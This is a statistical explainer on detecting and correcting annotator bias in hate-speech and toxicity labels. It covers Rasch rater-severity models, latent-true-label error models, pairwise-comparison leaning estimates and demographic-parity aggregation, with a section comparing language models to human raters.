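- τ(k) is the category threshold, the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

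All of these are in logits (natural log-odds), so they can be added and subtracted. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a threshold of zero. If the comment's level is 1.8, the question's difficulty is 0.5 and the rater's severity is 0.3, the log-odds of a yes are 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. The odds are e¹, or 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72 / 3.72 = 73%.

Now suppose that this rater is more inclined to see hate when a comment is about a particular group, and that this leaning is worth 0.35 logits. The log-odds rise to 1.35 and the probability to 79%. The odds have grown by a factor of e^0.35, or 1.42, but the probability has grown by a factor of only 1.09. The same leaning has different effects on probability at different starting points:

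| Log-odds without the leaning | Probability without it | Probability with it | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 1.39 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 1.17 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 79.4% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.6% | 1.01 |

An odds factor of 1.42 means that a rater is about 42% more likely to give the higher answer only when that answer was very unlikely to begin with.

On a question with five answers, the leaning changes the odds between each pair of neighbouring answers. "Strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" are four steps apart, so a leaning of 0.35 multiplies the odds of "strongly agree" against "strongly disagree" by 1.42⁴, or about 4.

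Once an exam board has estimated its raters' severities, it can correct for them. Eckes found that the severities of the 29 writing raters in his German exam spanned 4.26 logits. On a pass-or-fail question, that range is enough to give an essay an 89% chance of passing with the most lenient rater and an 11% chance with the harshest. He calculated the score each examinee could expect from a rater of average severity. Using these adjusted scores would have changed the final level of 13.5% of examinees in writing and 17.1% in speaking. One examinee was scored by the harshest rater and by a second rater who was also stricter than average. The adjustment raised that examinee's score from 4.33 to 4.65, enough to reach the top level.

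The correction assumes that all the questions measure one quality, but this assumption can fail. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, fitted the model to five raters' safety judgements of 100 chatbot conversations from DICES-350. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, although each rater was self-consistent. But the six safety questions covered topics as different as misinformation and political affiliation, and they did not seem to form a single scale. One severity figure per rater could then hide that someone is strict about misinformation and lenient about political content.

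### Three tests for a leaning

Averaging the severities of each rater group gives the group main effect. Researchers use three tests to detect differential rater functioning, where severity depends on the target group. Sachdeva and colleagues applied all three to hate speech.

*Separate fits.* The researcher splits the data by target group and fits the model to each part, keeping the question difficulties the same so that the two parts share a scale. Every rater who rated both kinds of comment gets two severities, and the difference between them is the rater's leaning:

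leaning(j) = α(j, comments about white people) − α(j, comments about Black people)

A rater with severities of 0.20 and −0.15 has a leaning of 0.35. A positive leaning means the rater sees hate more readily in comments about Black people than in those about white people.

To estimate rater-by-target terms, the researcher fits all the data together, with one severity per rater, and adds a term β(j, m) that adjusts the log-odds when rater j answers questions about target group m. In the Council of Europe guide's two-step procedure, the software first estimates the other parameters, then holds them fixed and estimates the adjustments from the residuals. Dividing an adjustment by its standard error gives a t-value, and researchers often treat values beyond ±2 as a sign of bias. This test can pick out individual raters, but a large dataset requires thousands of tests, which produce hundreds of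 false alarms.

A model with rater-group-by-target-group terms gives all raters in a group the same adjustment, μ(l, m), for each target group. With eight racial groups among both raters and targets, there are 64 adjustments. Each rater and each comment still has its own term, so a group's overall strictness doesn't affect the adjustments. Pooling raters makes small leanings easier to detect. However, like a regression without random slopes, the model has no term for individual raters' leanings, so the p-values may be too small.

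### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The data came from Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), who designed the dataset for this kind of model and described it in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated in August and September 2019. They chose many comments that a program had predicted to be very hateful or supportive, so the comments aren't typical of those platforms.

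Raters answered ten questions about each comment. The questions covered its sentiment, whether it was respectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanizing, whether it presented a group as inferior, whether it attacked or defended the group, whether it called for violence or genocide, and finally whether it was hate speech. The model combines the answers into a score that runs from supportive speech, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide. (Kennedy and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict this score from a comment's text.)

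Asking annotators ten questions about a comment can reveal group differences that a single label would miss. One comment argued that there are fewer female comedians because women "don't need to be funny to have sex". Women rated it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it wasn't hate speech. Sachdeva and colleagues picked this comment as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

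Two features of the corpus make leanings harder to detect. First, raters decided for themselves which groups a comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for race). Most of the other questions then asked about "the group(s) you previously identified", so two people rating the same comment could be answering about different groups. Second, Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers seemed to be of poor quality, judging this partly by how well the answers fitted the model. The basic model gives each rater the same severity for every target group, so a rater with a strong leaning also fits badly, and the filter could have removed some of the raters most relevant to a study of bias.

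### Leanings on comments about Black and white people

Sachdeva and colleagues began with separate fits, using 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and 7,333 of comments about white people; 4,276 raters had rated both kinds. The median leaning was 0.35 among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters (p = 0.00013), which correspond to odds factors of 1.42 and 0.97. The paper describes Black raters as "1.42 times more likely" to rate comments about Black people as hateful, which mistakes odds for probability. It also, in one sentence, calls Black and white raters "more lenient" towards comments about their own group, although the results show the opposite.

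The gap of 0.38 between the medians is more informative than either median alone. Analysts usually set the average rater's severity to zero, and if they do so in each fit, the average leaning will be about zero whatever the raters are like. The largest group's leaning will then tend to be near zero, so the white raters' median of −0.03 doesn't show that they are neutral. The Black raters' median of 0.35 also doesn't show whether they are especially sensitive to comments about Black people or especially tolerant of comments about white people.

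Leanings varied widely within both groups. Some Black raters saw hate more readily in comments about white people, and some white raters saw it more readily in comments about Black people, so a rater's race is a poor predictor of how that rater leans.

Political outlook had the smallest p-value of any attribute (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵), with liberals more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. Non-religious raters were also more sensitive than Christians, women more than men, and queer raters more than straight ones. Income and education made no significant difference. Sachdeva and colleagues report the largest effects for race, even though politics had the smallest p-value. The political groups were presumably much bigger than the group of Black raters, which makes a given difference easier to detect.

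Race probably explains little of the political effect, because being Black was only weakly correlated with being liberal (below 0.1). But Sachdeva and colleagues tested each attribute separately, so the effects of politics, religion and sexual orientation may overlap. When they compared comments about liberals with comments about conservatives, annotators' leanings again differed by politics. They also differed by sexual orientation, religion and gender, but not significantly by race.

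The rater-by-target terms showed a similar pattern for race. More Black than white raters were especially sensitive to comments about Black people, and the reverse was true for comments about white people. Most raters' adjustments, though, were not significantly different from zero, and a sizeable share of raters showed no leaning at all. Sachdeva and colleagues then looked only at raters with p-values below 0.10, to check that the pattern didn't come from running so many tests. This is a weak check, since about one in ten raters without any leaning would pass it. Still, chance alone would not make the direction of the leaning depend on the rater's race, as it did among the raters who passed.

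Leanings from the separate fits correlated at 0.77 with those from the rater-by-target terms. This is reassuring about the calculations, but both methods used the same ratings, so neither independently confirms the other.

Sachdeva and colleagues estimated the group-by-group terms from 55,603 ratings of comments about any racial group. In most groups, raters were more likely to give high answers for comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white raters (p = 0.0001), Black raters (p = 0.0007), Middle Eastern raters (p = 0.021) and Asian raters (p = 0.022). All four results would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the eight own-group tests, but the two weaker ones are doubtful because the model has no terms for individual leanings. Latino raters showed no significant effect despite a large sample. The smaller groups may have had too little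 data to show one. Most of the terms for comments about other groups were small, but Black and Latino raters were slightly less sensitive to comments about white people. Some of the Black raters' leaning of 0.35 may therefore come from tolerance of those comments.

Giorgi and colleagues, who used labels from the same corpus, found only a slight own-group effect, and some groups gave posts about themselves lower labels than outsiders did. The two findings are compatible because Giorgi and colleagues compared raw labels, in which a group that is lenient about everything also looks lenient about its own group. The Rasch model removes that general leniency, so a leaning towards the group's own side can show up.

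Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the majority group, here white raters, should receive "interventions" to make them as sensitive as minority raters. They argue that minority raters have experience that others lack, and that relying on them to label all the comments about their own group would burden them unfairly. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the model, because the estimates are just as compatible with training Black raters to match white ones.

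### Overlap between raters

The model estimates comments' levels and raters' severities from the same answers, so it can separate them only if the raters' comments overlap. Suppose Ana flags 60% of her comments and Ben flags 40% of his, and they have no comments in common. Their log-odds of flagging a comment are 0.41 and −0.41. Ben may be 0.81 logits more severe than Ana, or Ana's comments may be 0.81 logits more hateful, and any mixture of the two fits equally well. If they rate some of the same comments, the gap between their answers on those comments measures the difference in their severity. The overlap can also be indirect, as when Ana shares some comments with a third rater who shares others with Ben.

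In one session of the German exam, one of the 18 raters had only to mark two essays from each colleague's pile. Without that person, according to the Council of Europe guide, the other 17 would have formed unconnected groups of eight, seven and two, and nobody could have compared severity across the groups. Collecting more ratings wouldn't necessarily have helped. The guide describes a design in which four raters all mark one common essay and divide up the rest. This allows better comparisons than a design with more ratings in which the raters work in two pairs that have no essays in common.

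Kennedy and colleagues built overlap into their corpus. Each worker rated 20 new comments and six from a reference set shared by all workers. They grouped the new comments into blocks of four and assigned each block to four batches, so that each new comment would get about four ratings and each batch would share comments with several others. They also gave every rater comments ranging from mild to extreme, because ratings of mild comments alone would reveal little about how a rater treats extreme ones.

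Testing for a leaning also requires at least some raters in each group to rate comments about both Black and white people. If Black raters saw only comments about Black people and white raters only comments about white people, it would be impossible to separate a group's leaning from its general severity. Fitting the model separately to each half of the data requires still more overlap, because each half must have enough on its own.

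### What sparse data can detect

At least 4,276 raters gave the 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, an average of no more than 1.7 each. The corresponding figure for comments about Black people is 4.6. Each comment has ten questions, so a typical rater's severity is estimated from about 17 answers for comments about white people and 46 for comments about Black people. The Council of Europe guide cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 observations for a usefully stable estimate, and the estimate for comments about white people is usually based on well under 30.

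A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every question has two answers, each equally likely, and all the answers are independent. The standard error of a severity based on n answers is then 2/√n, and the standard error of a leaning is:

√(4/17 + 4/46) = 0.57 logits

As in the previous section, reliable detection requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For a single rater, that is 1.6 logits, or an odds factor of about 5. Detecting a leaning of 0.35 logits equally well would take about 510 answers on each target group, or about 50 comments per group. Questions with more than two answer options provide more information than this calculation assumes. But one person's ten answers about a comment often follow from a single overall impression (testing researchers call this a halo effect), so they provide less information than ten independent answers would.

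The many non-significant results for individual raters are therefore weak evidence that those people don't lean. The wide spread of leanings is also hard to interpret, because some of it is measurement error. This error affects group medians much less, since individual errors largely cancel out over many raters. A developer could use results like these to decide whether the make-up of a panel matters, but not which raters to retrain or dismiss.

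### When all the raters share a bias

If every rater is half a logit less sensitive to comments about Roma people, the model will estimate those comments' levels as half a logit lower and fit the data just as well. No rater will have an unusual severity or leaning, because both are measured against the other raters. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

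Eckes faced this problem when he tested the German exam for gender bias. The raters could tell each examinee's gender from the full name on the essays and recordings. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Either better performance by women or favouritism shared by all the raters would produce these gaps. Eckes had expected a small lead for women because a review of 165 earlier studies had found that they do slightly better on verbal tasks. He therefore concluded that the raters as a group were not biased.

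That conclusion is plausible, but the earlier studies fit it only loosely. They found a larger advantage for women in speech (0.33 standard deviations) than in essay writing (0.09), whereas in the exam the gap was larger in writing. A modest shared preference for women's essays would fit both sets of results.

Eckes also tested whether individual raters treated women and men differently. He compared the scores each rater gave to each gender with the scores the model predicted. One of the 58 rater-gender combinations in writing differed significantly from the prediction, as did one of the 62 in speaking. Chance alone would produce about three in each. Neither difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

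A direct comparison of each rater's severity towards women and towards men gave a less clear result. Before correction, the difference was significant for 3 of 29 raters in writing and 6 of 31 in speaking, where chance would produce one or two in each. Again, none of these differences remained significant after correction. But six is more than chance would usually produce, and three of those six raters were harsher on men while three were more lenient, so a few raters of the speaking test may have had opposite leanings that cancelled out in the average. Eckes notes that the tendencies were stronger in speaking and suggests that voices made gender more obvious. Each rater marked between 25 and 206 examinees, so this study could detect individual leanings much better than the hate-speech study could.

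### Language models as raters

Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to label text, and the same rating-scale model can compare the two kinds of rater. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They fixed the comments' hate speech levels and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity on that scale.

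On the 70 reference comments, all nine models had a lower severity than the median human, meaning they more readily rated comments as hateful. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, a much older and weaker model. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (a correlation of 0.52). Many of the 33 came from the same few companies, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

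A single severity figure hides differences between questions. The language models had an especially low threshold for labeling a comment hate speech, but generally a high one for labeling it dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. Human raters and models overwhelmingly agreed that one comment describing violence against disabled people was violent, but three-quarters of the humans rated it as a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the extreme questions more literally than people do.

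When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to give high answers. Their odds of doing so fell by factors of 1.31 to 1.84, or 0.27 to 0.61 logits. These shifts are about as large as the 0.38-logit gap between the median leanings of Black and white human raters.

Sachdeva and Boudol then tested for leanings by adding rater-by-target terms, using 5,990 comments about 14 target groups. The leanings were significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models identified hate more readily than expected in comments about Muslims, and most did so for comments about Jewish people, while comments about gay people generally had to be more hateful before the models gave high answers. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally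 had a higher threshold than expected and the less capable ones a lower threshold. This paper subtracts the leaning term where the 2022 study added it, so an odds factor above 1 here means that a model is less likely to identify hate. Each model rated thousands of comments, enough to make even small leanings significant, so the count of 82 doesn't show that the leanings are large.

Language models can also share a bias. On nine of the ten questions, the nine models agreed with one another more than the human raters did. This could just reflect similar training, though a developer might take it as a sign of quality.

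Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' levels at the human estimates, so a leaning is a departure from the judgement of American online workers in 2019, and that judgement is not a neutral standard either. If those workers underestimated how hateful comments about Muslims were, a language model that judged the comments correctly would appear oversensitive.

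## Models that estimate the true label and group error rates together

In a Rasch model, a rater who flags few comments has a high severity, whether he overlooks abuse or just avoids false alarms. Another family of models separates these two tendencies by assuming that every comment has a correct label that nobody recorded (a latent true label) and describing each rater with two rates. Sensitivity (1 − m in the earlier notation) is the share of truly toxic comments that the rater marks toxic. Specificity (1 − f) is the share of truly harmless comments that the rater marks harmless.

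### Error rates without an answer key

The idea comes from work on medical records. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each observer's error rate without knowing the patient's true response. Their method needs several raters to label the same items.

Suppose three raters label the same several thousand comments as toxic or not toxic. Their votes can form eight patterns, and because the frequencies of those patterns add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are each rater's sensitivity and specificity and the share of comments that are toxic. If the raters err independently of one another given the true label, the seven frequencies are usually enough to work out the seven unknowns. Two raters are not enough, because there are five unknowns and only three independent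 frequencies.

If "toxic" and "harmless" swap places in the model and all the rates change to match, the predicted votes stay the same, so adding raters doesn't reveal which version is correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by assuming that a specified rater is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each item's true label from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those labels. They describe it as slow but sure. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier that learns at the same time, so that the text of a comment (or, in their case, a medical image) also counts as evidence about its label. They start EM from the raters' votes. Because EM can settle on a solution that is better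 than similar ones but not the best overall, they suggest trying several starting points.

Estimating separate rates for the two kinds of error can matter a lot. In a simulation with three labels per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that when raters' error rates depended on the true label, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1% of true labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. When error rates did not depend on the true label and no rater was worse than chance, the figures were 88.7% and 85.4%.

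### One update, step by step

Two raters from group A mark a comment toxic, and one from group B marks it harmless. Group A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, while group B has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The classifier estimates from the text alone that the probability of the comment being toxic is p = 10%.

- probability of these votes if the comment is toxic: a = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324
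- probability of these votes if it is harmless: b = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.038
- updated chance that it is toxic: ap / [ap + b(1 − p)] = 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0342) = 49%

The majority voted "toxic", but the estimate falls just short of one-half. The same calculation in odds shows how much each vote contributes:

| | A "toxic" vote multiplies the odds by | A "harmless" vote multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
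| Group A | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Group B | 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 | 0.4 / 0.95 = 0.42 |

Group B raters seldom label harmless comments toxic but miss many toxic ones, so their "toxic" votes are strong evidence and their "harmless" votes are weak evidence. If the classifier's starting estimate were 11% instead of 10%, the result would be 51% and the label would flip.

In the next step, the comment counts as 0.49 of a toxic comment and 0.51 of a harmless one. Each A rater gets 0.49 of a correct detection and 0.51 of a false alarm. Adding up these fractions over all comments gives the new rates. For sensitivity:

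sensitivity = (sum of the chances for comments the rater marked toxic) / (sum of the chances for all comments the rater saw)

### Adding rater groups

The example gave everyone in a group the same rates. GroupAnno, the model that Liu and colleagues propose, lets individuals differ from their group. It treats a rater's sensitivity as a draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1, whose mean is:

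overall average + gender effect + age effect + … + individual deviation

Specificity has an equation of the same form. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take the share of raters who marked a comment toxic as its first estimated chance of being toxic.
2. Update that chance using the votes, the current error rates and the classifier's estimate, as in the example above.
3. Adjust the classifier, the group effects and the individual deviations slightly to fit the updated chances better.
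4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The group effects are meant to help with raters who have labelled very little. A simpler formula from Raykar and colleagues, for a beta distribution with fixed settings, shows how. If the distribution peaks at a group's sensitivity of 60% and carries as much weight as 20 toxic comments, a newcomer who catches both of the toxic comments she sees gets an estimate of (12 + 2) / (20 + 2) = 64%, not 100%. Someone who catches 180 out of 200 gets (12 + 180) / (20 + 200) = 87%, because the group matters less as evidence about the individual accumulates. Until there is enough of that evidence, the labels of a careful rater from a group with a poor record get too little weight.

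GroupAnno gives a rater the same sensitivity for comments about women as for comments about men, so it can estimate group main effects but not rater-target interactions. Raykar and colleagues similarly assume that a radiologist is equally sensitive to every kind of tumour, but admit that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are better at spotting particular kinds.

### Measuring groups against the majority

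Before fitting the model, Liu and colleagues looked for group differences in three sets of labels on Wikipedia comments, with about ten raters per comment. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each pair of groups in the share of comments they marked positive.

| Groups compared | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
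| No bachelor's degree minus degree | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Native minus non-native English speakers | 5.6 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

The directions are the same in all three columns. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the personal attack and aggression labels cover the same comments and all three tasks are similar.

They then calculated each rater's sensitivity and specificity and ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between groups. Age had a significant effect on sensitivity in all three datasets, language in two and gender in one. All three attributes had significant effects on specificity in every dataset. Education had no significant effects, even though the table shows gaps between education groups, possibly because the analysis included all four attributes at once and education overlaps with the others. The analysis counts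 each rater as one observation, so it doesn't treat repeated ratings from the same person as independent. But the published sums of squares depend on how many raters each group has, so they don't show how large the differences are.

These error rates are circular because Liu and colleagues measured them against the majority vote. In the earlier example, men mark 25 of 100 comments as toxic, and women mark the same 25 and 20 more. Suppose members of each gender always agree with one another and three people rate each comment.

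| Panel | Women's sensitivity | Women's specificity | Men's sensitivity | Men's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men, one woman | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Two women, one man | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, but women seem to raise false alarms when the panel has two men, and men seem to miss toxic comments when it has two women. The analysis of variance can therefore show that the groups label differently, but not which group is wrong.

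A rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which makes everyone look more accurate. If three people label comments by tossing coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time.

### Planted bias and real labels

Simulated data avoid this circularity because the researchers know the answers. Liu and colleagues created two sets of points in the shape of circles and moons, with 40 simulated raters and four labels per point. They set a sensitivity and a specificity for each of four rater groups. GroupAnno estimated all eight rates to within 0.06. This is a good result, but the simulated raters erred in the way the model assumes.

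The next table compares GroupAnno with majority vote and with the model of Raykar and colleagues, which gives each rater their own error rates but ignores groups. The figures show accuracy in recovering true labels or, where stated, the accuracy of the trained classifier.

| Data | Majority vote | Individual rates only | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated circles | 71.6% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Simulated moons | 75.1% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
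| Meeting transcripts | 78.6% | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| Meeting transcripts (classifier) | 84.6% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Wikipedia aggression (classifier) | 80.3% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Wikipedia personal attack (classifier) | 77.9% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Wikipedia toxicity (classifier) | 79.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement over majority vote comes from modelling individual raters. Group effects add between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. On the meeting transcripts, where raters marked whether someone was giving or asking for information, a method that models neither sensitivity nor specificity recovered 82.3% of the labels, almost as many as GroupAnno. Only five people rated the transcripts, so the effects of gender, race and first language can hardly be separated from the raters' personal habits.

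The classifier trained on majority votes was right on only 79% of the test comments in the Wikipedia toxicity data, which is suspiciously low. The published scores imply that between 10% and 14% of those comments counted as toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would be right at least 86% of the time. Something other than the quality of the labels probably lowered the classifier's accuracy, so the comparison with individual rates is more informative.

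### When raters share a mistake

Like the Rasch model, GroupAnno and its predecessors can't detect a mistake that every rater makes. They can also underestimate the accuracy of raters who avoid a common mistake. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 10 are openly abusive, 10 are abusive in coded language and 80 are harmless. Only group B, which might be the community that the comments attack, understands the code. Every comment has two raters from group A and one from group B. The model can fit the votes best by treating the A raters as perfect. It will then count B's correct labels for the 10 coded comments as false positives and estimate B's specificity at 80/90, or 89%.

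Mistakes that raters only partly share still distort the estimate, because the models multiply the raters' probabilities as if the votes were independent. In the 49% example, suppose the second A rater always votes the same way as the first. The second vote then adds no information, and the correct estimate is 17%. With five such A raters against one B rater, the correct estimate is still 17%, but the model would give 99%. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption "is not true in general", and give the example of advanced cancer, which almost every radiologist recognises.

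Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes raters are independent can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many raters are added, even if each rater is better than chance. In their construction, nearly all raters vote the same way on positive items, and sometimes they are nearly all wrong. The method then treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence for the wrong label. A rule that uses both the direction of the votes and how strongly the raters agree gets almost every item right.

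That rule works because raters form blocs on positive items but not on negative ones. For real data, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate such patterns by adding a term for each pair of raters who tend to vote alike. With six language models as the raters, this did better than the older methods on three tasks, including toxicity. Another recent method, *JABER* (2026), considers two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive. But if the new judgements come from people with the same bias, they will look like further evidence that the label is correct.

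### Leanings in pairwise comparisons

Some raters compare two people instead of labelling one at a time, as when a recruiter picks the better of two candidates. BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons) estimates each rater's leaning for or against a target group from such choices. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, in which every candidate i has a hidden score s(i), and the probability of choosing i over j depends on the difference between their scores. BARP adds a leaning θ(k) for rater k, which raises the perceived score of everyone in one group:

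log-odds that rater k picks i over j = [s(i) + θ(k)g(i)] − [s(j) + θ(k)g(j)]

Here g is 1 for members of that group, such as women, and 0 for everyone else. If a woman and a man have equal scores and the rater's leaning is 0.5, the rater picks the woman 62% of the time. When both candidates are women, the leaning cancels out. The algorithm alternates between improving the scores and improving the leanings, much as EM alternates between estimating labels and estimating error rates.

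In a simulation, 50 raters each compared 100 pairs drawn from 100 items. When their leanings ranged from −5 to 5, BARP's estimates were typically off by about half a unit. Methods that ignored leanings ranked the items less accurately as the leanings grew.

The simulated groups had the same distribution of true scores, as BARP requires, but its developers acknowledge that real groups may differ systematically. As in the Rasch model, a bias that all the raters share looks the same as a real difference between the groups, so the comparisons can't show whether the average rater is neutral.

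The main test of BARP on human raters used faces of people whose ages were known. Online workers judged which of two people looked older, and 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons, about 61 each. BARP estimated each worker's leaning towards seeing men or women as older without using the known ages. The estimates formed a bell curve centred near zero, so there was no clear overall tendency to see either sex as older. Workers with an estimated leaning towards seeing men as older more often picked the man when the woman was older, and those with the opposite leaning more often picked the woman when the man was older. In same-sex pairs, errors were unrelated to the leaning.

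A real leaning would produce this pattern, but so would chance. The same answers determine both the leaning and the errors, so a worker who picked a few extra men by chance would get a higher estimated leaning and more errors in the same direction. Estimating leanings from half of each worker's answers and counting errors in the other half would be a fairer test. The BARP paper also interprets a leaning of θ as "θ years older", but θ is measured in log-odds.

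A second test shows how much BARP's results depend on its assumption that groups are equal. The developers simulated comparisons between 1,000 American law students, using admission test scores, undergraduate grades and first-year grades as three "raters". All three appeared biased in the same direction on race, and BARP's corrected ranking placed white and non-white students at similar levels. Because BARP assumes that no gap should exist, it would have removed most of such a gap whatever the cause, though unequal schooling may well explain this one.

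### Combining labels under demographic parity

Researchers can also impose parity between target groups directly on the combined labels. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) chose demographic parity because it can be checked without true labels.

With enough good raters, ordinary majority voting produces combined labels in which the gap between target groups approaches the gap in the true labels. For example, if the good raters are right at least 70% of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than 71% of raters must be good.

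In small crowds, majority voting can magnify a bias that the raters share. Suppose each rater marks 55% of comments about one group and 45% of comments about another as toxic, a gap of 10 points. If the votes are independent within each target group, the gap grows to 15 points with a majority of three raters and 31 points with fifteen. Singer and colleagues derive a limit on this growth that rises with the square root of the number of raters. Actual votes on the same comment tend to agree because some comments are more toxic than others, so the gap would usually grow less than it does with independent votes. Their simulation doesn't really test this growth, because half of the items in each target group are positive and the simulated raters err equally in both directions. Each rater therefore marks half of each group positive, which leaves no gap to magnify.

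Their method, FairCrowd, starts with an estimated chance that each item is positive, which can come from the vote share or a Dawid-Skene model. It then sets a different cut-off for each target group so that the groups' rates of positive labels differ by no more than a chosen amount. If the two groups are equally common, the cut-offs might be 60% and 40%. The comment with a 49% chance of being toxic would then be labelled "toxic" if it concerned one group and "harmless" if it concerned the other. Items exactly on a cut-off may get a random label. Singer and colleagues prove that the method makes the fewest errors possible under the constraint, provided the estimated chances are right.

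FairCrowd was tested on online workers' predictions of whether 1,000 COMPAS defendants would reoffend, and on two sets of online comments. It generally gave more accurate labels than an earlier method that flips labels until the groups match, especially when the permitted gap between groups was small. On the most unbalanced data, hate speech aimed at gender groups, the results varied more and the two methods were closer in accuracy. Limiting the gap usually reduced accuracy, although on the COMPAS predictions, majority vote with FairCrowd was about equally accurate at every permitted gap.

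Using the constraint means assuming either that the target groups have equal true rates or that their labels should match regardless. One set of comments was split into those that mention a disadvantaged group and those that don't, and there is little reason to expect the two to be toxic at equal rates. In the first section's example, where 40 of 100 comments about women and 20 of 100 about men are toxic, strict parity would require at least 20 wrong labels. Singer and colleagues themselves show that a rater who treats identical items identically can still have a parity gap if the two groups' items differ.

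### One truth or several?

All these models assume a single true label or score for each item. Chew and colleagues offer a way to check this assumption using the model of labelling error from the first section. Separating a rater's stable tendencies from situational noise, such as tiredness, requires each rater to judge the same items more than once.

In one dataset, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each of 500 items a label and a written explanation. Two months later, the four reviewed the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

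Chew and colleagues first defined an error as a departure from the consensus label. By this definition, errors depended mostly on the item. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between the two rounds. When they instead defined an error as a label that the same rater later rejected, almost all the systematic variation was between raters (standard deviation 1.19), with hardly any between items (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first definition but lower odds under the second, so people tended to keep their own readings of ambiguous sentences. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items.

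They use the reviews to test whether people share one truth or have different ones. They model the log-odds that a reviewer accepts a label as the sum of four effects: the item, the labeller, the reviewer, and the pairing of labeller and reviewer. If there is one shared truth, some items should be hard for everyone and the other effects should be small. If people have different truths, particular labellers should stand out and certain pairs should consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

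| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller-reviewer pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth. Their own criterion doesn't clearly support this, because it requires the labeller and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance, and both are much smaller. The reviewer has the largest effect, but this could just mean that some reviewers are stricter than others, which is compatible with a single truth.

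The pair effect is the best evidence for individual truths, but in four of the 16 pairs, people reviewed their own labels. If people recognise their own reasoning or still agree with it, those four pairs could produce some of the effect. Chew and colleagues also point out that two raters might agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they call the result evidence towards individual truths, not proof.

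The study had four raters, too few to compare rater groups. Running the same test on toxic comments would require many raters from each group to label the comments, explain their labels and later review one another's explanations. If women and men each accepted their own group's reasoning much more often than the other's, it would be hard to justify a model that assumes one true label per comment.

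## Whether a rater's group helps predict that rater's labels

The models in the previous section try to recover a correct label, but researchers can also test for group differences without one. They train one model on comments alone and another on comments plus facts about each rater, such as age and race, then have both predict labels held back from training. If a rater's group helps predict that rater's labels, the second model should make smaller errors.

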